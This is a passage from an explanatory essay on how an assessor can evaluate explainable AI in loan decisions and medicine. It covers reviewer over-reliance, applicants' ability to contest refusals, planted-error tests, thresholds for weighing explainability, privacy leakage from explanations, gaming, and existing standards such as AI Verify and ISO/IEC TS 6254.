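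The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 experiments in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* and conclude that research still lacks a clear account of how explanations lead to real-world outcomes. They call for more work on language models and on long-term effects.

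The older finding that has held up best is that explanations don't reliably help people catch errors. Schemmer and colleagues listed five earlier studies of explanations that show which inputs mattered for a particular output. Two found that the explanations improved reliance, two that they harmed it, and one that they made no difference. The 2026 results are also mixed. The finding that people absorb a system's bias has held up too, in medicine in 2023 and in hiring in 2025. The stronger claim that explanations generally make over-reliance worse has not held up, since explanations reduced it in the large mazes and made no clear difference in several other experiments.

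### Two ways to read the weak results

Either explanations don't help people overrule wrong decisions or, as Buijsman infers, the explanations in these experiments didn't give people real understanding. For example, a clinician who sees a coloured patch over a rib may not realise that the model is using bone density to guess the patient's age.

The maze results give Buijsman's reading some support, because a better explanation of the same wrong answer eliminated over-reliance. But participants learned nothing about how the AI worked; the line helped because it let them check the answer against the maze. The results therefore favour explanations that direct reviewers to facts in the file, and are weaker evidence about explanations of the model's inner workings.

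Buijsman's reading also risks letting people blame any failed experiment on a bad explanation. An assessor can avoid this by testing understanding separately. Before reviewing the 200 files, reviewers could predict what the network would recommend if an applicant's income or postcode were different. If those who predict well still accept the network's errors, a lack of understanding does not explain why.

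Some errors are impossible to catch, however good the explanation. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If an applicant loses their job a year after getting a loan and defaults, nothing in the file could have warned the reviewer. Experiments that include many such errors will make explanations look weak. This is another reason to plant mistakes that a careful person could find, because the lender can't then attribute missed errors to bad luck.

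On the present evidence, the lender has good reason to give reviewers explanations that they can check against documents, but not to treat a heat map or a fluent written explanation as a safeguard until its own reviewers have used it to catch errors.

### Time, workload and blame

Suppose a proper check of payslips and bank statements takes ten minutes. If the network is wrong in one file out of five, a reviewer who checks everything finds an error about every 50 minutes. If it is wrong in one out of twenty, the reviewer finds one about every 200 minutes. A manager who has bought a better system may see this as a reason to cut the time per file. At two minutes per file, reviewers can't do the check, so they have the right to overrule the network but no practical way to tell when they should.

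Experiments provide little evidence about such conditions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters benefited about as much from the AI in the second half of the task as in the first, but they worked for only an hour. In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) note that it is often unclear when people can rely on AI appropriately and when explanations can help. The assessor should therefore run the test under the lender's real conditions, by mixing files from fictional applicants into the normal queue on a busy afternoon. Asking reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation gives more information, but it makes them think harder than usual. If staff don't normally do this, the assessor should instead compare them with a separate group that sees no recommendations.

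Reviewers also have to consider who will get the blame. If a reviewer overrules a refusal and the borrower defaults, the accounts show the loss next to the reviewer's name, but if the reviewer accepts a wrong refusal, the applicant leaves and nobody finds out. A reviewer who is fairly sure the network is wrong may still find it safer to agree, and a better explanation won't change that.

The lender can reduce this imbalance by requiring a short reason for accepting a refusal as well as for overruling one, letting staff overrule without a manager's permission, and counting the planted errors they miss when it assesses their work. It should not set a quota for overruling, because staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random, which would produce results like those of the sceptical reviewers, or worse.

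It may also be better not to show reviewers the recommendation at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy, and proposes this as an alternative to giving people advice. The lender could have a reviewer and the network judge each file separately and send disagreements to a second reviewer. Suppose the network is right in 80% of cases, reviewers alone are right in 75%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then wrong in

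0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

of files, so only that share of wrong decisions would go through without a second look. In the test without explanations, reviewers let the network's errors stand in 30 of 200 files, or 15%. The price is that they would disagree in 35% of cases, and a second person would have to read all those files. The arrangement also works less well if the errors are related. If the reviewers distrust the same postcodes as the network, they will agree with many of its unfair refusals without ever having seen them.

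## Checking that affected people can challenge a decision

If the network wrongly refuses an applicant and the reviewer upholds the refusal, only the applicant is left who might notice the mistake. The refusal letter may be accurate and clear but still not help the applicant show that the decision was wrong. An assessor therefore also has to check whether applicants can find mistakes in their own cases and get the lender to correct them.

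### Recourse, contestability and justification

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes of explanations: justification, recourse and contestability. Justification, as they use the word, concerns the system as a whole. The lender has to show that the network is reliable and fair enough to use on anybody, and experts judge that largely from its overall record. Recourse and contestability concern a single decision. An applicant who learns that an income of €5,000 a month would have been enough, and looks for a better-paid job, is using recourse to change a future decision. An applicant who tells the lender that it has the wrong address is contesting a past decision.

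Recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was right, so the lender and the applicant can work together. In a dispute they are opponents. The applicant has to find the error, and the lender may prefer that nobody does, since an error can damage trust in the lender or make it liable. A single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes, because recourse advice should mention things that people can change, such as income, while a complaint about discrimination usually depends on things they can't easily change, such as ethnicity or age.

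How much evidence an applicant needs depends on what the evidence is for. Huang and Grote require only enough to trigger a review. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what should make the lender reverse its decision. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement about counterfactual explanations.

### What makes a decision wrong

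Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims, without asking whether those aims are good. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ, such as 80%. There are then three decisions to compare:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1, which means that the applicant would in fact repay.
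- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ. Here x is the applicant's true data, and p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with such data.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

Someone with a 60% chance of repaying a loan might repay it in full. Refusing that person is justified by the evidence but is still the wrong way to treat them. The decision can also be wrong because the model estimates the chance badly or the person's file contains mistakes.

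Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to rank what an applicant might be able to show, with the strongest ground for reversal at the top:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the system ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true data justify a different decision | Wrong data on file; equally good models that disagree |
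| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar data | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar data | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

### Why an odd explanation is not enough

People often hope to contest a decision by pointing to something absurd in its explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case in a decision tree they trained on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

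That is a good reason to distrust the tree, which was right in only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. But it doesn't show that this applicant should have got the loan, because the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

A toy example in the same paper illustrates this. Each applicant has a single input x between 0 and 1, the true chance of repayment equals x, and the threshold for approval is 50%. The faulty model estimates the chance as 2x for anyone below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else. It estimates 40% for an applicant at 0.2, and the lender correctly refuses the loan, since the true chance is 20%. It estimates 52% for an applicant at 0.26, and the lender approves the loan, although the true chance is 26%. The first applicant can truthfully complain that a nearly identical applicant got a loan, but the lender's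 mistake was approving that second loan.

The theorem behind this example assumes that the two people should get the same decision, which isn't always true. A lender may approve an 18-year-old and refuse a nearly identical 17-year-old, who can't legally sign the contract.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. At x = 0.6, the toy model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. LIME would report this correctly, and the estimate is wrong, at 80% instead of 60%. But the model rightly approves everyone within 0.1 of that person, because their true and estimated figures are all above the threshold. Even this weaker conclusion depends on three assumptions: the expected direction is correct, LIME varies the inputs independently and only close to the case, and its simple formula fits the model closely enough.

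Anchors are rules that nearly always produce the same decision in similar cases. Under the lender's original rules, "flagged postcode and income below €3,500" always leads to a refusal. An applicant might answer with a different rule, such as "anyone with large savings deserves a loan". Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the applicant's rule is correct and the two rules overlap enough, the model makes a mistake in some similar case.

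The paper understates the applicant's position. If the savings rule is correct and covers the applicant, the refusal itself is wrong, and the applicant can show this without an anchor. The paper's counterexample avoids this conclusion only because its rule does not cover the person concerned. The practical difficulty is getting the lender to accept such a rule, since large debts may outweigh large savings.

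### Wrong data on file

The simplest reason to reverse a decision is a factual mistake. Suppose the refused applicant had moved to an unflagged postcode before applying, but the lender's file still shows the old address. With the right address, the score rises from −1 to 6 − 3 = 3, which is enough for approval. The refusal can be reversed without deciding whether the postcode rule is fair. If the applicant moved only after the refusal, the original decision used correct data, so the move is a reason to apply again.

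The theorem for this case assumes that the model decides correctly when it has correct data. This is a strong assumption, but the lender would struggle to reject it without questioning the model it relies on. The applicant must also prove the true facts, and the correction must change the result. If the file had the right postcode but wrongly listed an open loan, removing the loan would raise the score from −1 to 2, and the refusal would stand.

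Applicants can find such mistakes only if they see the data. Some of it comes from outside sources, and a court record, for example, may belong to another person with the same name. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it included that ratio. Showing Aisha the whole record and asking whether it is correct is easier and more reliable. An assessor should check that the lender does this before deciding, or at the latest in the refusal letter.

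### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the lender finds that a version of its model without the postcode rule predicts repayment just as well. That version gives the applicant 3 points and approves the loan. Unless the lender has another good reason to prefer the version with postcodes, the refusal rests on an arbitrary choice of model.

Training a model involves many choices, some based on knowledge of the subject and others arbitrary, such as the number used to start the random number generator. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

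To measure the disagreement, the lender could repeat its training process 100 times with different choices. Say that 40 of the resulting models approve the applicant and 60 refuse. Only one decision can be epistemically correct. If it is approval, 60 of the models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 40 are. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore prove that

chance that the process decides wrongly ≥ the smaller of the two shares,

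which is 40% here. The proof assumes that the applicant's data are correct, that the lender's own model is a random draw from the process, and that the shares describe all the models the process could produce. To estimate those shares, the lender has to draw the rival models at random too, without regard to the applicant. A single hand-picked rival, such as the version without postcodes, does not establish the bound, because someone who tries enough models may well find one that approves.

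Small samples can also hide disagreement. If one in ten possible models would approve, five random rivals will all refuse 59% of the time.

The 40% describes the training process, not the refusal the applicant received. If refusal was right, the lender happened to draw one of the 60 models that got it right. The bound also can't exceed 50%, so it can never show on its own that a decision was probably wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues still count multiplicity as a ground for reversal, because the lender has no better evidence for one model than for another. Their argument is persuasive when the models split almost evenly, but much less so when 95 out of 100 refuse. A close split is certainly enough to trigger a human review, and the lender could report the split in the refusal letter. The main drawback is that the lender has to train many models and check that each meets its standards.

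### Evidence that the system ignored

An applicant with an open loan and a perfect repayment record could accept every figure in the file and still argue that the lender overlooked that record. Freiesleben and colleagues compare the applicant to a student who responds to a professor's accusation of cheating by producing handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

Their argument rests on the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They add a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The theorem assumes perfect probability estimates with and without the extra evidence. The proof also works only for a threshold of 50%, although the theorem is stated without that restriction.

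With a stricter threshold, new information can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose 200 applicants each appear to have an 85% chance of repaying, and the lender requires 80%. It approves them all, and 30 default. New documents then show that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 75%. The lender now approves only the first half, of whom 5 default, and refuses 75 people who would have repaid. That makes 80 wrong decisions instead of 30. The lender may still be better off, because its strict threshold implies that it considers a default much worse than a lost customer. This gives applicants a reason to want the right to submit evidence of their own choosing, but not to want the lender to collect more about everyone.

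New evidence is also hard to assess because the lender has no model that includes it, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters. An assessor should check that the lender has someone to review such evidence and that this person has the authority to approve the loan.

### Letting people test their own suspicions

All three kinds of evidence take the lender's standards as given. They don't help someone who objects that a rule is discriminatory, since an unfair postcode rule might predict defaults well. Huang and Grote argue that in such cases a counterfactual like "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to justify demanding a review. It should count even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

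An applicant often needs more than the counterfactual to contest a rejection. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get several low-skilled service jobs after an algorithm considered his personality test results. He needed to know that a better result would have led to an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work, which reports from previous jobs could help establish. An employer can't know in advance which counterfactual will be useful to which person.

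An explanation can't easily list every combination of changes that would reverse a decision. A model might reject a Black woman, a white woman and a Black man but accept a white man with the same CV. Changing only the Black woman's race or only her gender would still lead to rejection, so checking one trait at a time would reveal nothing. Three traits give seven combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023.

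Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose a limited number of changes themselves and see what the model would have decided. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal. The refused applicant could enter an unflagged postcode, see an approval, and use it as grounds for a complaint. The lender's own letters might never have provided those grounds. The lender would have to let people change inputs it considers unchangeable, and keep the version of the model that made the decision.

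The limit on attempts protects the lender's secrets and other people's data, because enough answers can let someone reconstruct a model. Four scores would be enough to reconstruct the original rules: one for the applicant's own file, and one each after changing only income, loans or postcode. Answers of only "approved" or "refused" reveal less. But with a tighter limit, an applicant is more likely to run out of attempts before finding the problem.

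Many people wouldn't know what to try when challenging a decision. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to have chronic fatigue. Vegans are more prone to iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. To contest the prediction, Yaojun has to know that these facts are connected. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the system and the field could help people choose their questions.

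That would cost money, and access to the model could also help well-off people manipulate their applications. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but they argue that counterfactual letters alone are not a cheap substitute for this kind of support.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can also make people less likely to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports their answers on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked in general, and to 4.33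 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

Fewer appeals may be good or bad, depending on whether the rulings were right, which these averages don't show. It is worrying that the general explanation had almost as much effect as the specific one, because people can't use the general one to check whether the AI made a mistake in their case. The researchers found that explanations built trust mostly by making people feel respected, and a polite but uninformative letter might do that too. The participants only imagined losing, so the effect on real appeals could be larger or smaller.

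Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. The lender then hears from 10 people with a good case and 40 without one. If a soothing letter reduces appeals by the same proportion in both groups, to 30 in total, only 6 people with a good case appeal. A letter that helps people recognise mistakes might also lead to 30 appeals, 18 of them with a good case, but the lender's complaint statistics would look the same as with the soothing letter.

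Some legal scholars think the usual explanations do more to reassure people than to help them challenge a decision. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they satisfy a formal duty without giving consumers anything they can act on. For example, an applicant who is told that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal isn't given an argument they can answer. In Górski's earlier research, even lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of LIME and SHAP.

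Górski wants lenders to give a legal justification instead, meaning the facts, the relevant rules and the reasoning that connects them. (Huang and Grote use "justification" for the system as a whole.) A Polish court that relies on an expert can't just say that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard. Like the normative explanation Vredenburgh asks for, this justification would let applicants dispute both the address on file and the lender's reason for deducting points.

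A justification can be convincing even when the decision had a different cause. Górski suggests that language models constrained by logical rules could draft justification letters, but acknowledges that such models present false information as fact. An assessor should therefore accept a legal justification only if it also passes the faithfulness tests.

According to SmarterArticles' blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal explanations require understandable causes and normative reasons, which most machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide. That objection is much stronger against the lender's network than against its three original rules.

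### A test with planted errors

An assessor can test directly whether people can challenge a lender's decisions. The assessor recruits volunteers and gives each one a fictional identity, with payslips, proof of address, loan statements and a refusal letter from the lender's system. Most of the refusals contain an error that, once corrected, should reverse the decision, and the rest are correct. The volunteers may complain through the lender's normal channels, and the staff who handle complaints don't know which cases are fictional. The assessor uses fictional cases because it would be unethical to plant errors in real applicants' files and make some of them lose loans.

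With 100 volunteers in each group, the results might look like this:

| Case | Noticed the problem | Complained | Got the refusal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, flagged postcode on file | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| Strong evidence that the system has no field for | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| Correct refusal | – | 25 | 2 |

The lender corrects 54% of the postcode errors, give or take about 10 percentage points for chance. Most of the failures happen because people don't notice the old address, so printing the file's contents in the letter should help. In the second group, staff turn down 24 of the 30 complaints. Better letters would do little about that, so the lender would have to give staff more time or authority. The last row is included to catch a lender that passes the test by accepting every complaint.

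Experienced loan officers should agree beforehand that the evidence in the second group of cases justifies approval. The assessor can add cases on which equally good models disagree, to see whether the lender tells applicants about the disagreement. The assessor can also add cases in which the rule behind the refusal can be discovered only by changing the postcode.

To compare explanations, the assessor can randomly assign volunteers to get the current letter, the letter and the data on file, or the letter, the data and five queries. The best version gets the most errors corrected without many more reversals of correct refusals, even if people find another version more satisfying. The volunteers should include people who struggle with official letters, and the assessor should report their results separately. Volunteers who have all the documents in one folder have an easier task than most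 applicants, but less reason to persist. Paying them a small amount for each corrected error gives them more reason to persist and makes the test more realistic.

The assessor should recheck the corrected files a few months later, because a credit bureau that still has the old address may send it to the lender again.

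## Weighing explainability against accuracy, fairness and security

The assessor now has separate results for accuracy, fairness and security, for whether the letters are true, and for what reviewers and applicants can do with them. The lender must combine these results to decide whether to deploy the system, restrict it to certain uses, or reject it. That decision can depend as much on the rule for combining the results as on the results themselves.

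### Averages and minimum thresholds

Suppose the lender is choosing between two systems, each scored from 0 to 1. The explainability score is the share of 50 volunteers who can say, after reading a refusal letter, what would have got them the loan.

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Security | Explainability | Plain average | Average with explainability counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.775 | 0.68 |
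| System B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.756 |

A wins on the plain average, and B wins if explainability counts twice. It takes much less than that to change the winner. If the other three criteria each have a weight of 1, the systems tie when the weight w of explainability satisfies

2.80 + 0.30w = 2.38 + 0.70w,

which gives w = 1.05. Hardly anyone could say why the right weight is 1.00 and not 1.10, so a manager who has already seen the scores can pick the weight that produces the preferred winner.

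A minimum threshold of 0.50 on every criterion excludes A, whatever its other scores. Unlike a threshold, an average lets strengths on other criteria compensate for missing reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether such compensation is acceptable, so choosing between the two methods means taking a side. There is a strong case for using a threshold for automated refusals.

Thresholds have problems too. With 50 volunteers, chance can move a score of 0.50 by about 0.14 in either direction. The assessor should therefore look for at least 32 successes out of 50 to be reasonably sure that more than half of all applicants would understand the letters. B has 35 and A has 15, so luck is unlikely to explain either result. It also makes little sense to use the same threshold for every criterion, because 0.50 is far too low a minimum for accuracy when a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no decisions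 right.

The lender can also raise the threshold with the stakes:

| Use | Minimum explainability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the post by department | None | Passes | Passes |
| Advising a reviewer | 0.50 | Fails | Passes |
| Refusing loans automatically | 0.80 | Fails | Fails |

Under this rule, the lender would restrict both systems. B could advise reviewers, and A could sort the post, a task for which its greater accuracy is a good reason to choose it. The numbers here are invented, and real ones would also require judgment, but the lender can at least set them before anyone sees the results.

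The kind of explanation people need also depends on the use. In Sheh and Monteath's example, someone asks a service robot about a surprising action, and a plausible account may be enough even if it isn't the true one. An investigator checking compliance needs the true reason, but can probably cope with a technical presentation. A lender might therefore set a high threshold for truth and a low one for readability in its reports to regulators, and high thresholds for both in its letters to applicants.

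### Scores without a common unit

Accuracy here is the share of decisions that are right, while security might be the share of staged attacks that fail. Averaging the two scores counts 0.01 of accuracy as worth the same as 0.01 of security, even though there is no rate for converting one into the other.

The choice of tests can therefore determine which system ranks higher. Suppose the testers staged 100 attacks, of which A withstood 93 and B 80. They then add 100 easy attacks that both systems withstand. The security scores rise to 0.965 for A and 0.90 for B, and B overtakes A on the plain average, 0.795 to 0.784, although neither system has changed.

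Averaging can also hide failures within explainability itself, which Paterakis and colleagues observed in 2025 still had no standard definition or method of evaluation. Suppose 90% of volunteers understand the lender's letters, but only 30% of the letters give the true reason for the decision. The average is 60%, which passes a threshold of 50%. Yet this system is worse than one whose letters are false just as often but understood by nobody, because more people will act on the false reasons.

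The assessor should therefore report several results and set a minimum for each:

- the share of sampled letters that pass the tests of faithfulness;
- the share of applicants who can use a letter to say what would have changed the decision;
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, alongside the share of correct outputs that they overrule;
- the share of wrongful refusals that applicants get reversed;
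- any rule that changes many decisions but never appears in the letters.

Sheh and Monteath's categories suggest a further split, between telling people which inputs mattered and telling them how. "Your postcode counted" tells them only which input mattered, while "Your postcode is on our list and took 4 points off your score" also tells them how.

### What explanations give away

A truthful explanation contains information about the model and the person it concerns, and outsiders can misuse both. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of such misuse and found three main risks.

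Outsiders can use explanations to copy a model. In one study, a copy of a system that reads handwritten digits took 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the queries returned detailed explanations, and 1,000 when they returned only the answer. In another study, on census data, a copy built using counterfactual explanations agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries.

They can also infer whose records the developers used for training, which could reveal that somebody once borrowed from the lender. On data about home-equity loans, one method based on counterfactuals correctly identified 5.1% of the people in the training data and wrongly placed 1% of the others there. In several tests on two other datasets, it did little better than guessing.

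Finally, outsiders can work out personal data from an explanation that they find or steal. Under the lender's original rules, the refused applicant's income had a Shapley value of −1. Someone who knows that each €1,000 is worth 2 points, and that the average applicant earns €3,500, can calculate that this applicant earns €3,000. The lender should protect a letter containing such an explanation as carefully as a payslip. Leaving sensitive traits out of the model doesn't remove this risk, because some researchers have inferred race or sex from explanations of models that didn't use them.

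*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. With a stronger attack, the explanations revealed up to 74.9% more about who was in the training data than previously reported. Capping extreme values, hiding some of them and adding noise cut this leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. A lender can't assume the same figures for loan data, or that these measures would also prevent copying. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

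Part of an attack's success may also have nothing to do with explanations. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the same attacker with and without them:

leakage due to explanations = attack success with explanations − attack success without them

In a study that used recordings of brain activity, counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of guesses about who was in the training data from 58% to 77%. The assessor should ask how much the lender's letters raise the accuracy of such guesses, since otherwise the lender could blame the letters for a weakness that the network has anyway. Stopping the letters might not remove the added risk, because some attackers can build their own explanations from the network's outputs.

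Copying mainly harms the lender, while the other two risks harm the people in the data, so a single security score obscures who is harmed. The lender can accept the risk of copying, and publishing its three rules would mean accepting that risk completely. But it has no right to accept the other two risks on behalf of its customers.

### When people game the rules

Lenders also worry that applicants who know how they are scored will manipulate their scores. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured such manipulation in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that scored people by how they used their phones, as some lenders do, and offered participants money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

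Revealing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. The loss was about 8% for models designed to expect manipulation, which account for how easily people can change each behaviour. For instance, participants found it easier to change how many messages they sent than how many they received, so a model can rely less on sent messages. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

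Another defence is to drop an input that people can fake, but this can be unfair. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes "piggybacking" in the United States, where companies charge people to be added to a stranger's old, well-kept credit card account. The good history then appears in the applicant's credit record, although their ability to repay hasn't changed. Leaving such accounts out of the score doesn't clearly change its overall accuracy, but makes it significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

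*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that organisations often overstate the danger of gaming. It uses the word only for behaviour that gets people results they don't deserve. An applicant who pays off a loan after reading the lender's letter has become a better risk, so that isn't gaming, but moving the loan into a partner's name for a week would be. People also can't game characteristics they can't change, such as their age.

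Keeping a decision rule secret doesn't fully prevent gaming. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people who don't know the rule still try to improve their chances, for example by opening or closing credit cards. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that revealing only part of the rule is also risky, because people who rely on an incomplete explanation may misread the model and act against their own interests.

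### Giving each audience what it needs

A lender can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately what to disclose, when and to whom, as Cofone and Strandburg propose. They argue that organisations can publish error rates and the distribution of decisions across groups without helping cheats or competitors. An organisation should have to justify any large gaps in those figures, and disclose more if it has no good justification. In their view, an organisation that can't produce error rates for an important system fails a minimum standard.

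For the lender, tiered access could look like this:

| Audience | What they can see | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Error rates and approval rates by group, types of data used, test results | Figures that identify nobody |
| Applicant | Own data, true reasons, a few "what if" queries | Identity check and a limit on queries |
| Reviewer | The applicant's documents, the reasons, known weaknesses of the system | Access only to assigned cases |
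| Assessor or authority | The model, training data, logs and all explanations | Confidentiality and a record of access |

A limit on queries slows people who want to copy the model, but Oksuz and colleagues note that some attacks need so few queries that they look like normal use, and an attacker who needs more can spread them over several identities. The identity check is therefore at least as important as the limit. Neither helps if someone steals stored letters, so the lender also has to restrict access to the letters and delete them when they are no longer needed.

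### When accuracy can justify a lower threshold

Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients with sepsis a year. An opaque alarm detects 180 of them, and the best readable alarm detects 150 with the same number of false alarms. If earlier treatment would save one in ten of the 30 extra patients, the opaque alarm would save three more lives a year than the readable one.

An explanation would achieve relatively little when the alarm sounds. The doctor has only minutes to read it, the patient may be unconscious, and further tests will soon show whether the alarm was right. By contrast, an applicant who is refused a loan can read the letter and has weeks to do so, and nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An opaque model is also usually only slightly more accurate than a readable one on the kind of data used in loan decisions.

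High stakes don't always call for a higher threshold for explainability, because they make both mistakes and missing reasons more serious. Mamun and colleagues call explainability crucial in newborn care, where the stakes are very high, because caregivers expect transparency. A better rule is to raise the threshold with the harm that reasons could prevent, and to lower it only if the hospital has measured a gain in patients' health over the best interpretable model. A higher accuracy score is not enough, since doctors may ignore correct alarms that they don't understand.

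Even then, the explainability threshold shouldn't fall to zero. Doctors need to know for which patients the alarm is unreliable, and the hospital needs records that let it investigate a death. The exception should also have an end date, because a readable model may later perform as well. It shouldn't extend from sepsis alarms to the waiting list for hip operations, where there is time to give reasons.

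The hospital and the company that sells the alarm both have an interest in a low threshold. Cofone and Strandburg describe organisations that make such decisions as agents of the public that also pursue their own interests, and conclude that these organisations shouldn't decide alone what to disclose. The same reasoning applies to setting thresholds. A public authority could set the threshold for each type of decision after hearing from the people affected, and an independent assessor could measure whether a system meets it. The organisation would then choose among the systems that pass. Where no authority has set a threshold, the organisation can agree on one with representatives of patients or applicants before testing starts.

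They may well disagree. A more accurate alarm saves some patients and fails others without explanation, and no formula settles how to weigh one group against the other.

### What the existing instruments measure

An assessor doesn't have to start from nothing, but the existing instruments contain more questions and guidance than measurements.

In 2020, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its ethics guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for organisations, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Its explainability questions cover whether organisations explain the system's decisions to users and continue to survey whether users understand them. The checklist sets no pass mark for these surveys, and users may feel that they understand an explanation that is false.

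FUTURE-AI, a 2025 health care guideline from an international group of experts, recommends that developers first establish with users what explanations they need, and then evaluate the explanations. Developers still have to choose most of the evaluation methods and decide what result is good enough.

AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, covers 11 principles and has two checks for explainability. In the first, the company uses technical tools to calculate how much each input contributes to the model's output, and keeps the values. In the second, a company that chose a less explainable model documents its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. For each check, the company ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

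The first check produces numbers that describe the model's inputs but don't show whether the explanation is good. The lender could answer "yes" even if its feature attributions fail every deletion test. This check also doesn't apply to generative AI, so a lender that uses a language model mainly has to produce documents. A separate transparency check requires evidence that the company tells people which factors led to a decision, but not evidence that those factors are the true ones. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail".

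In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes explainability methods, gives guidance on choosing them, and has sections on evaluating explanations and on re-evaluation. Its stated scope does not include setting a pass mark.

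Assessors should read the definitions in documents such as ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025 carefully. In that draft, an explanation can express either a rationale, which is what a decision was based on, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision. Because a justification need not have influenced the system, a letter that fails every test of faithfulness might still count as an explanation. The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. An assessor could measure this by having people predict decisions from the letters.

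Outside testers may become easier to find. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the AI Verify Foundation planned to start accrediting testing companies by the third quarter of 2026. The announcement emphasised breaking through a system's safeguards, so accreditation may not show that a company can test explanations.

### The assessment file and when to test again

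The assessment file should let another assessor repeat the work and see how the results led to the decision. For the lender, it would contain:

- the decision that the system makes or supports, the people it affects and the explanations they are owed;
- the exact version of the model, its instructions, its data sources and the program that writes the letters;
- the thresholds, with the date and the names of the people who set them;
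- the results for readable alternatives, and the reason for rejecting them;
- each test result on its own, with the number of cases, the margin of error and examples of failures;
- the privacy tests with and without explanations, and the rules on who may see what;
- the final decision, any restrictions, objections from people who disagreed, and an end date.

The lender also has to keep records while the system runs. AI Verify's checks include logging all inputs and outputs, and whether a person accepted or rejected each recommendation. They also include recording the distributions of inputs and results, so that the company notices when those distributions shift.

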